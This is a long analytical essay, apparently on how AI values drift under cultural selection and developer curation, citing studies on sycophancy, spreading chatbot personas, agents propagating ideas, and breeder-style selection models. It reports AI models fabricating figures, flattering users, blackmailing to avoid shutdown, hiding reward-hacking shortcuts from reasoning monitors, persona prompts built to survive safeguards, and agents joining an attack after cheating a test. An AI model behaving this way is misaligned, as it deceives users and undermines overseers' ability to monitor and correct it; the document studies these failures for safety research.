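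The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new source texts per task. The gains in popularity were modest. After training with text feedback, the audience preferred Qwen's social media posts to those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. Its sales pitches barely improved (50.5%).

GPT-4o then checked every message for misbehaviour. These are the rates before training and after text feedback, with the relative change in brackets:

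| What the judge looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| "Disinformation" in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |
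| "Disinformation" in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |

El and Zou counted a rise in misbehaviour in nine of ten cases (five measures for each of two models). They define "disinformation" narrowly, as any number or statistic that the source text doesn't contain. This includes correct figures from elsewhere but excludes false statements without numbers. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the post written after text feedback gave the number as 80. El and Zou also treat populist language as misalignment, though it needn't be dishonest.

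The relative figures make some small changes look large. Qwen's near-tripling was a rise from 17 to about 49 posts in 1,024 that contained new numbers. For Llama, the count fell from about 80 to 57, which is still more than Qwen's. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama's training. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024. It could easily be noise, because the judge scored each set of pitches three times, and two of the three scores were 2.54% both before and after training.

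Qwen's rise in new numbers is much clearer, since it appeared every time the judge scored the posts. But the audience's choices probably don't explain all of it. Picking the better of two messages can at most double the frequency of a rare trait, which would take new numbers from 1.66% to about 3.3%. The rate reached 3.97% after the simpler training and 4.79% after text feedback. Some of the excess may be chance, because the counts are small, but learner bias may also have contributed. For example, a model trained on vivid posts might start to write more vividly in general and invent details to do so.

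The new numbers appeared in fewer than 5% of Qwen's posts, so they couldn't have produced its full gain of 7.5 percentage points even if every such post had won when it would otherwise have lost. The invented numbers look more like a by-product of an appealing style than the main reason for Qwen's popularity.

### Other audiences

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again became more popular, but the effects on honesty were more mixed. Across both models and both kinds of training, 18 of 20 measurements of misbehaviour had risen with the first audience, and 13 of 20 rose with the second. Misrepresentation still increased by an average of 18.0% in relative terms, and populist language by 19.3%. On average, new numbers were as common in campaign statements as before, and encouragement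 of unsafe acts fell slightly. Llama's posts contained fewer new numbers after training with either audience.

Thirty-eight people also chose between sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training. They preferred the newer pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). Training on a simulated audience therefore made Llama's writing more appealing to real people too, at least for sales. We can't tell from this test whether people liked the false claims, because it didn't compare accurate pitches with inaccurate ones.

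The simulated readers could not penalise fabricated claims because they saw only the two messages, never the article behind them. Real people can sometimes check a claim. A customer who orders a silicone watch case, for example, can see what it is made of when it arrives. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated information. How much approval erodes honesty should therefore depend on how easily the audience can check claims, and the readers in this experiment could check almost nothing.

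The experiment also covers only one round of training, so we can't tell whether the effects would accumulate over generations. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the audience's choices, and no messages spread on the web, so the set-up is closer to post-training on user ratings than to selection by spread. They didn't fine-tune a model on randomly picked messages for comparison, which would have shown how much of the change came from the audience and how much from training on model output. Still, after a single round, Qwen's posts became more popular and less faithful to their sources, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

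### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

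In post-training, OpenAI combines several reward signals, each based on a different standard, such as correctness or safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

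User approval also affected the decision to launch. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users. OpenAI therefore used audience approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence that the model was ready. Throughout this period, its published target for the model's behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

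OpenAI's account of the update is good evidence of how a developer can select for flattery by accident, but weaker evidence of how much each cause contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and the company published no figures for how much flattery increased or how much of the increase came from the ratings.

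OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. User feedback also helped expose the problem over the following weekend. People may press thumbs-up on one flattering answer and still object when every answer flatters them, so the effect of approval on a model's honesty depends partly on when the developer asks users for it.

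### Personas that users copied

A developer can withdraw a model in about a day, but not the text that people have already saved and posted. The best-documented example is Sydney, a persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and became famous for its strange and seemingly sincere way of relating to people. Microsoft changed the chatbot within weeks, but users, bloggers and journalists had already published many of its conversations.

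In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had 12 models write fables, sometimes with no instruction except "You are Sydney". They report that newer models can imitate the persona because their training data included its texts and much commentary about it. In one fable, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated nearly identical phrases, as Sydney did. The habit probably began as a sampling fault in the original chatbot that the newer models don't have.

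Text that spread because people found it striking seems to have reached later models. But these models played Sydney because someone asked them to, as they could play a villain from a novel. Milička and Bednářová built a collection of texts for other researchers and didn't measure whether the models' ordinary behaviour had moved towards Sydney's.

In 2025, users began to copy personas on purpose. Adele Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) and found many people who said they had "awakened" a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The resulting personas wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Users shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", which are files meant to restore one particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked.

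Other accounts describe the same kind of copying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted the message into several conversations and revised it along the way. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit user who joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

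This kind of copying selects for personas that people want to keep and show to others. Lopez thinks that most of these personas reinforced false beliefs, including an inflated sense of the user's own importance. If so, users were spreading text that pleased them and was often untrue. One commenter on the essay objected to the comparison with parasites, suggesting that users may have believed they were helping sentient beings in trouble, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. The two explanations differ on whether flattery or sympathy led people to do the copying.

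The withdrawn GPT-4o update can't have started the trend, because Lopez dates the surge to the beginning of April, about three weeks before that release. Lopez mainly suspects an earlier update on 27 March. These cases also don't show how common such personas were, because Lopez looked for people who posted about them in public.

Lopez also found that many of the personas' manifestos were explicitly meant to get their ideas into the training data of future models. This doesn't show that they succeeded. Even if the posts got past a developer's filters, a model might learn from them only that some chatbots wrote this way in 2025. None of these accounts includes a proper test, which would train one model with these posts and another without them, then compare how the two behave when nobody mentions spirals.

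The wave had begun to subside by August 2025. *persona self replication experiment* (2026) attributes this to OpenAI, which trained its models against such personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and eventually removed GPT-4o from the chat interface. Some users tried to move their personas to other companies' models, but this generally failed because a pasted conversation doesn't reliably produce the same character in a model with different weights. The paper's own experiment had more success by fine-tuning the receiving model. *The Artificial Self* (2026) describes selection for AI identities that persist and spread as "currently comparatively weak", but predicts that it will compound.

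### Spread between running copies

Values might also spread without retraining. Many copies of a model can work in the same codebase, share memory files or read the same web pages, so text that one copy writes can change how others behave. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) that this is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer's aims in the near future.

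Mallen argues that a model may behave well in every test and still adopt a harmful goal on rare occasions, such as during an unusually ambitious task. Most such lapses would end with the task, but a copy that has a long-term goal can advance it by recruiting other copies of the model, for instance through notes in a shared memory file. Goals that lead copies to spread them would therefore become more common, and a developer that had tested the model only before release would miss the change. As an example of a stray trait spreading this way, Mallen cites the period when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Mallen still thinks seriously dangerous goals are quite unlikely to spread for now, because models are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

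Critics reply that selection among written memories should be weaker and less harmful than selection in training. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights over many attempts, whereas a note can only influence a model whose weights stay fixed. Long-term schemes are also less likely to spread, because a memory that helps with today's task may be copied today, while one that won't help for six months will go through very few rounds of selection. On this view, if training hasn't produced a desire for power, shared memory probably won't either, and careless work or cheating on tests would spread first.

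Defenders of the argument answer that a model's work persists in deployment, unlike in training, so the model has more opportunity to consider what future copies will do with it. They add that a single ambitious task could produce a dangerous goal without many rounds of selection. The disagreement is therefore partly about how models reason when their work has lasting effects, and neither side has much evidence on that.

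An experiment by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, gives the critics some support. They put six AI agents on a shared coding project and instructed one to spread an idea through messages. Harmful ideas, such as the belief that AI should dominate people, generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread.

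In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost each conversation afterwards, so an idea could survive only in the files they kept. Some messages spread through ten meetings in a row but changed on the way, because each agent retold them in its own words. One message began as a claim that AI depends on American civilisation and ended as a remark about depending on Linux computers. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that retelling often shifted a message towards something the agents found more palatable. The audience here was other models, and their preferences made the content milder. Messages with instructions to copy them word for word changed less.

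The researchers used another model to generate many versions of each message and kept those that spread best, so these results don't show how often harmful ideas would arise without this deliberate selection. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

In a larger case in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared a message board, and 700 of them later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), Chassang considers it plausible that ideas replicated among the agents, as those with visible successes persuaded others to join them. The attack grew out of attempts to cheat an automated test, which is closer to what the critics expected to spread first than to a long-term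 plan for power. But the case also shows that agents can draw hundreds of others into serious misconduct within days, without retraining.

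## What does deliberate curation by developers change, and what does it miss?

A developer can work against drift, learner bias and audience tastes by choosing the next model's training data and what it is rewarded for. In some experiments, these choices changed a model's behaviour a great deal. But developers can select only for what they can measure, and a model may also change in ways nobody measured.

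### Where developers intervene

Developers can first curate when they select web text for training. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists filters for duplicates, unsafe material and poor quality. Such filters can make flattery rarer, but they can't add a kind of candour that hardly anyone has written down.

Synthetic data gives developers more control, because they choose the model that generates it, the prompts and which results to keep. They can also write principles and train a model on text about them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this after pretraining and before training on examples of good behaviour. Two models then trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles the earlier text covered. The effect of an example therefore depends partly on what the model learned before it.

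Rewards act on a model's outputs rather than its training data. The model generates many answers, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely.

Developers' choices may affect more than one generation of models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the targets developers set for today's models will strongly influence much more powerful ones, even though OpenAI intends its document to apply only zero to three months ahead. Recursive training is one way this can happen, because a developer that uses one model to write the next model's examples can pass on much of what the first model learned, including habits that aren't described in any document.

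### The breeder's equation

Farmers change a herd by choosing which animals breed, a practice that Darwin called artificial selection. The breeder's equation predicts how far the average will move in one generation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

- $S$, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population.
- $h^2$, the heritability, is the fraction of that advantage that reaches the offspring. The square is part of the symbol.
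- $R$, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

If a model's answers average 60 on a test of candour and the developer trains the next model on answers that average 70, a heritability of 0.4 means the next model should gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 points and average 64.

In the Price equation, the covariance term for this example would be +10 and the transmission term −6. Breeders often work backwards, dividing the response by the selection differential to get the "realised" heritability. A developer could do the same for any trait it can measure in both the training data and the finished model.

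Breeders also get changes they didn't select for. For example, chickens bred for fast growth often had weak legs. Similarly, a developer who selects short answers could end up with a model that leaves out warnings.

A traditional breeder has to choose among the animals that exist, and a developer who selects among a model's outputs has the same limit. But unlike a breeder, a developer can also write new material, or have a model write it to order. An experiment at Anthropic allows a rough comparison of selecting outputs and writing new material.

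### Good behaviour and the reasons for it

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this. Their three tests gave a model the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

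The first attempt resembled selective breeding. Claude generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and responded to them, and a model acting as judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had behaved well. Training on these lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. If Claude misbehaved about as often in the generated dilemmas as in the tests, the selection differential was 22 points and the response was 7, which gives a realised heritability of about 0.3.

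The team then had Claude write the responses under extra instructions, such as to operate openly and oppose deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The judge again kept only good behaviour, but the assistant in these transcripts more often explained why it was refusing. The best version cut misbehaviour to about 3%, which would be a realised heritability of nearly 0.9.

The judge rated the behaviour in both datasets equally good, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would have expected the same result from training on each. The difference came from the reasoning around the behaviour, which the team had added by changing how Claude wrote. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, since the team got similar results when it repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

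In the most efficient dataset, users described a difficult situation of their own, in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas faced by the AI itself. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the rewriting, and a developer who had only picked the best drafts might have missed it.

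Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In separate experiments, this training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests, the gains from documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that when post-training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of which probably came from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. If the explanation is right, audiences could still influence a carefully trained model, because the pages they spread help determine what it falls back on.

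Anthropic tested its own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't cover. Still, the advice data contained no blackmail scenarios and no AI acting on its own, so the improvement on the tests can't come from memorising the right responses.

### Checking answers against the truth

Curation is more reliable when there is a right answer. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues trained models on generated data for two tasks, calculating the eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news. Performance fell on both when the data was unfiltered. Filtering the data with a verifier, a program or model that separates good answers from bad ones, could prevent the decline even if the verifier was imperfect.

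Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers will then be correct. Filtering like this works because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A verifier that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would leave that share at 60%, however many answers it rejected.

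Gilestro simulated what happens when the check disappears. Sixty agents, each with 12 traits, evolved for 80 generations on a problem in which the value of one trait depended on the others. An agent's score was

$$g \times \text{true fitness} + (1-g) \times \text{agreement with the other agents}$$

When the score included true fitness, the population came close to the best solution. When $g$ was zero, it settled confidently on a wrong answer. Gilestro points out that this version fails by construction, since a rule that rewards agreement produces agreement. The other comparisons are more informative. Even with true fitness in the score, the population got stuck on worse solutions if agents couldn't combine their traits or if nothing preserved variety. Accurate scoring can't select a good variant that the population has lost or never produced.

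Gilestro also tested whether checking works with real language models. Three lineages, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, learned a new skill in each of six generations and could merge by averaging their trained weights with those of another lineage. Lineages that always merged fell from 65% accuracy to 27%. Lineages that kept a merged model only if it outscored the unmerged parent finished at 79%, about the same as those that never merged (80%). Checking prevented the damage, but so did a rule to stop merging after the second generation.

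Unlike these tasks, values mostly don't have answers that a program can mark, so a developer who wants honesty or good judgement usually has to rely on ratings. Guo and colleagues' quality filter, which counteracted learner bias in sentence structure, also relied on ratings, which came from another model.

### When a score and its target come apart

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) modelled what happens when such ratings are only partly right. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score (how good it looks to an evaluator) and a true value (how much good or harm it does). Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if it scores well but does harm.

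In a version with three clusters of beliefs, which Eicher calls benign, neutral and deceptive, 31.8% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the starting pool. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that selection tripled the share of deceptive beliefs. The 10% includes only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 31.8% includes every harmful belief with a good score, whichever cluster it came from. The neutral cluster is centred close to zero on both measures, so it contains many such beliefs from the start. For example, if each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other two clusters were equally large, about 24% of the starting pool would already have been deceptive in the second sense.

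Eicher's simplest version allows a fair comparison. There, scores and true values follow a bell curve with correlation $\rho$, and the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{2\pi}$$

With a correlation of zero, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25% to 34.7%. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs before or after selection.

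When scores had zero correlation with true value, the average true value hardly changed, ending at −0.028 with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. The average score still rose a lot, because selection removed low-scoring beliefs whether or not they were harmful. Harmful beliefs that scored well then made up a larger share of the population. At intermediate correlations, selection did improve true value, but by less than it improved scores. In this model, a belief that scores one standard deviation above average has an expected true value only $\rho$ standard deviations above average, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true value.

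A steady supply of new beliefs widened the gap. In a later version, Eicher let beliefs change at random between generations, as they might when a developer fine-tunes a model or mixes in new data. Under the strongest selection, the average score reached 0.96 with these changes, compared with 0.70 without them. True value was slightly negative, and lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak (−0.058).

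Better tests helped, but not always by themselves. When the evaluator's scores tracked true value more closely over time, the deceptive share fell by 4.4 percentage points. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done on its own. Combining both measures with random changes in beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering the score. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so the result doesn't show whether all three are necessary. These simulations didn't use a language model either, so they show what follows from the assumptions, not how common the problem is in practice.

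*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

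If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of the original 100 appeared in the reasoning, and 80 of the later 126, so openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about a tenth while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

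In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty made the model take more shortcuts, since that might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned a reward. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

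Training on a test can similarly hide a problem. When Kutasov and colleagues trained on dilemmas like those in their tests, misbehaviour fell on the tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

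Anthropic's interpretability team has written that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is more pessimistic than the one in *Teaching Claude Why*, but the two are compatible. The advice data improved behaviour well beyond the situations it covered, but Kutasov and colleagues had to try many datasets to find it, and their first attempt barely worked. Without some tests kept out of training, a developer would have had trouble telling the good dataset from the bad ones. A developer also needs a test for the right trait, and OpenAI had none for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

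### Traits that pass through a filter

Filtering depends on a reader or classifier being able to recognise the unwanted trait in the text. Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this is not always possible. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

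Harmful traits passed on as well. When the researchers made a teacher misaligned, its students became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also occurred with computer code and with written reasoning about maths problems.

The transfer generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't encode the trait in a form that any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two networks start from the same weights, a small training step that makes the student's output more like the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. The student then picks up some of the teacher's other behaviour.

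For recursive training, this matters most inside a single company. Most model-written text on the web will come from models that don't share a starting point with the model that learns from it. But a developer often uses one model to write training data for a closely related one. If the first model has an unnoticed fault, reading every example it wrote won't reliably catch the fault, so the developer also has to examine the model itself.

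Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice data, although Claude Opus 4 was available, because Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in their tests. This is more like choosing a breeding animal than choosing among texts. Choosing a model this way would protect against faults that show up in the tests, but not against others.

### When the curator is a model

Claude did nearly all the work on the advice data, writing the scenarios and then drafting, reviewing and rewriting the answers. People could hardly have produced or read so much text, but when a model both writes and judges the data, its errors can affect what the next model learns.

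Curation went wrong at one stage of the same project, when the team chose training examples with the preference model that scores answers during Claude's post-training. These examples worked even less well than the ones that had lowered misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising the right behaviour in such situations. If the model selecting the examples has the same blind spot as the model being trained, it will approve examples that don't correct it.

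But the rewriting step succeeded with Claude Sonnet 4, a model that had the fault the team wanted to remove. The constitution probably made the difference, because Claude could apply a written principle in front of it more reliably than it could act well unprompted. The constitution stayed the same while Claude rewrote thousands of answers, so the process had a standard from outside the model. If Claude could also have revised the constitution each time, its errors could have entered the standard too.

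Models now also design the training itself. In research from August 2026, Anthropic had Claude develop ways to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed, and excluded methods that damaged general ability. It also forbade Claude from distilling its own alignment into the other models by training them to imitate it. A monitoring agent read every proposed method before it ran. Claude's best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, this arrangement depends on a benchmark being able to measure the failures, and on a monitor that is itself a model.

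A model may also complicate curation by forming its own view of what the developer is looking for. OpenAI found that one of its experimental models reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and what the test would reward. Such reasoning can be wrong. For example, a model may correctly identify a safety test but conclude that it rewards obedience, when the intended behaviour is to refuse a dangerous instruction.

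In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it attributed to its developers, which might help them curate later models. But Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

A model might give approved answers in training only so that its other tendencies survive. The breeder's equation doesn't allow for this, because a chicken doesn't change its behaviour to influence its descendants. The selection differential would be large, since the chosen answers would look excellent, but the response to selection would be small wherever the model believed that nobody was scoring it. A developer could look for this by comparing the model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in situations that closely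 resemble ordinary use.

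## Which of these forces counts as a cultural optimizer, and could it overcome a developer's corrections?

Curation lets a developer correct a model, but it can also move the model away from the developer's goal when the developer measures the wrong thing. Curation is therefore a candidate for a cultural optimizer, along with the forces it works against.

An early version of the idea came out of the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Alignment researchers already distinguished the objective that training rewards from the objective a trained model ends up pursuing. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti suggested a third, a "memetic objective", under which ideas spread for their own sake, sometimes at the expense of the other two. They expected it to matter more as AI systems became more connected, but gave no way to tell whether a particular process has one.

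### Four tests

The definition of a cultural optimizer supplies three tests, and the developer's interests add a fourth:

- The process pushes a trait in a consistent direction, so repeated runs from the same starting point move together.
- Its criterion, meaning whatever makes one trait do better than another, is independent of the developer target.
- Its effects accumulate, because each generation starts where the last one ended.
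- The push is strong enough to leave a gap after the developer has corrected the model.

| Force | Consistent direction | Independent criterion | Accumulates | Survives correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | No | Only as scatter | Mainly as lost rare traits |
| Learner bias | Yes | Yes | Up to a balance point | Unknown for values |
| Selection by spread | If tastes are steady | Yes | If model text fills enough of the corpus | Unknown for values |
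| Developer curation | Yes | Only where the proxy is wrong | Until the developer fixes the proxy | Yes, where the proxy is wrong |

Drift fails the test of direction because it favours no trait on average, even though one could argue that commonness is its criterion, since rare traits disappear first. It can still damage model values without optimizing anything.

Learner bias passes the first three tests. Liu and Han's models moved in nearly the same direction in both runs, towards a style that no developer had asked for, and the change built up over five generations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment more closely related to values in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three models on eleven mixtures of survey answers from two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans. On the questions that training had covered, the models' answers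 were more lopsided than the mixture. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed this exaggeration. Here the bias favoured whichever opinion was already in the majority, so its direction depended on the starting point.

Whether learner bias is cultural is debatable, because its criterion lies in the learner and would operate even if one model trained alone on its own text. Cultural attraction theorists would reject this objection, because they emphasise how learners transform what they pass on. A more practical doubt is that the change learner bias produces tends to level off. The frequency of function words had almost stopped falling by the tenth generation, whereas selection can keep favouring new variants for as long as they appear.

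Selection by spread best fits the idea of a cultural optimizer. It favours whatever gets a text copied, and if readers' tastes stayed stable, it would keep pushing in the same direction. But nobody has traced a value through the whole loop, from readers' choices through a web corpus to the next model's behaviour. Human text in the corpus also weakens the effect.

Developer curation has a consistent direction and can be very strong, but it selects for the target as measured. If the measure is accurate, curation is an optimizer that serves the developer's goals, so it fails the test of independence. If the measure is wrong, curation also optimizes for the error, and the resulting divergence survives correction because the correction itself causes it. Developers can replace bad measures. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, so the error had little time to accumulate,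 but that depended on users noticing the flattery. Users have much less to notice if a model has learned to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning.

### How strong does correction have to be?

A simple model shows what the fourth test depends on. Suppose a developer wants flattery in 2% of replies, and let $g_t$ be the gap between that target and the model of generation $t$. Three numbers determine what happens next:

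- $s$ is the pressure, the amount by which other forces widen the gap in each generation.
- $c$ is the fraction of the measured gap that the developer's correction removes.
- $e$ is the error in the measure. A model that seems to be exactly on target is really off by $e$.

After the pressure has acted, the developer sees a gap of $g_t + s - e$ and removes a fraction $c$ of it:

$$g_{t+1} = g_t + s - c\,(g_t + s - e)$$

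The gap settles at the level where correction removes exactly as much as pressure adds:

$$g^{*} = \frac{s(1-c)}{c} + e$$

With a perfect measure and a pressure of 0.05, or five percentage points per generation, the gap settles at 0.05 if each correction removes half of it, because pressure raises it to 0.10 and correction halves it again. If each correction removes only a twentieth, the gap settles at 0.95.

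| Fraction removed ($c$) | Final gap with $e = 0$ | Final gap with $e = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 |

A slight pressure can therefore slowly produce a large gap if correction is weak. With $c = 0.05$ and no gap at the start, the gap would be 0.38 after ten generations.

Stronger correction shrinks the first term of the formula but does not change $e$. Even with no outside pressure, a developer who starts with a perfect model and keeps correcting it towards a faulty measure will end up with a gap of $e$, and stronger correction will produce that gap sooner.

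If drift moves the trait up or down at random by about two points per generation, the average gap across many lineages doesn't change, but individual lineages scatter around it by about 1.2 points when $c$ is 0.5 and 6 points when $c$ is 0.05. A steady push of two points per generation would produce gaps of 2 and 38 points at the same values of $c$.

Kutasov and colleagues' attempts to stop Claude misbehaving in fictional dilemmas give a rough idea of realistic values of $c$. Their first dataset removed about a third of the misbehaviour, and their best removed about 95%. Against a pressure of five points per generation, those corrections would leave gaps of about 11 points and 0.2 points. Both figures assume that the tests measure the whole problem, which Kutasov and colleagues don't claim.

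The model is only illustrative. The pressure can't stay constant near the extremes, since a share can't exceed 100%. Selection by spread also starts slowly, so early correction is much easier. A filter that removes one flattering text in eleven would cancel a 10% copying advantage at any share. But the filter has to recognise flattery to do this, and the flattery that survives will tend to be the kind it misses.

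### Does post-training reset what pretraining passes on?

If post-training erased everything a model had picked up from its predecessors' text, nothing from pretraining could accumulate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, leans toward this view and calls pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment.

Other researchers have argued that pretraining is hard to erase. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that models were easier to train back towards an earlier stage than forward to a later one, and that aligned models quickly returned towards their pretrained behaviour when further training pushed them that way. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the pretraining corpus has more influence because it is vastly larger than the alignment data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025)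 reports that models largely kept their base model's cognitive biases after training on different sets of instructions. However, cognitive biases aren't values, and the evidence that models are easier to train back comes from training error, which is an indirect measure of behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For some models, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faced a tempting choice and behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option. The ordinary model picked the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 9% after training on documents about well-behaved AIs and 51% after training on documents about badly behaved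 ones.

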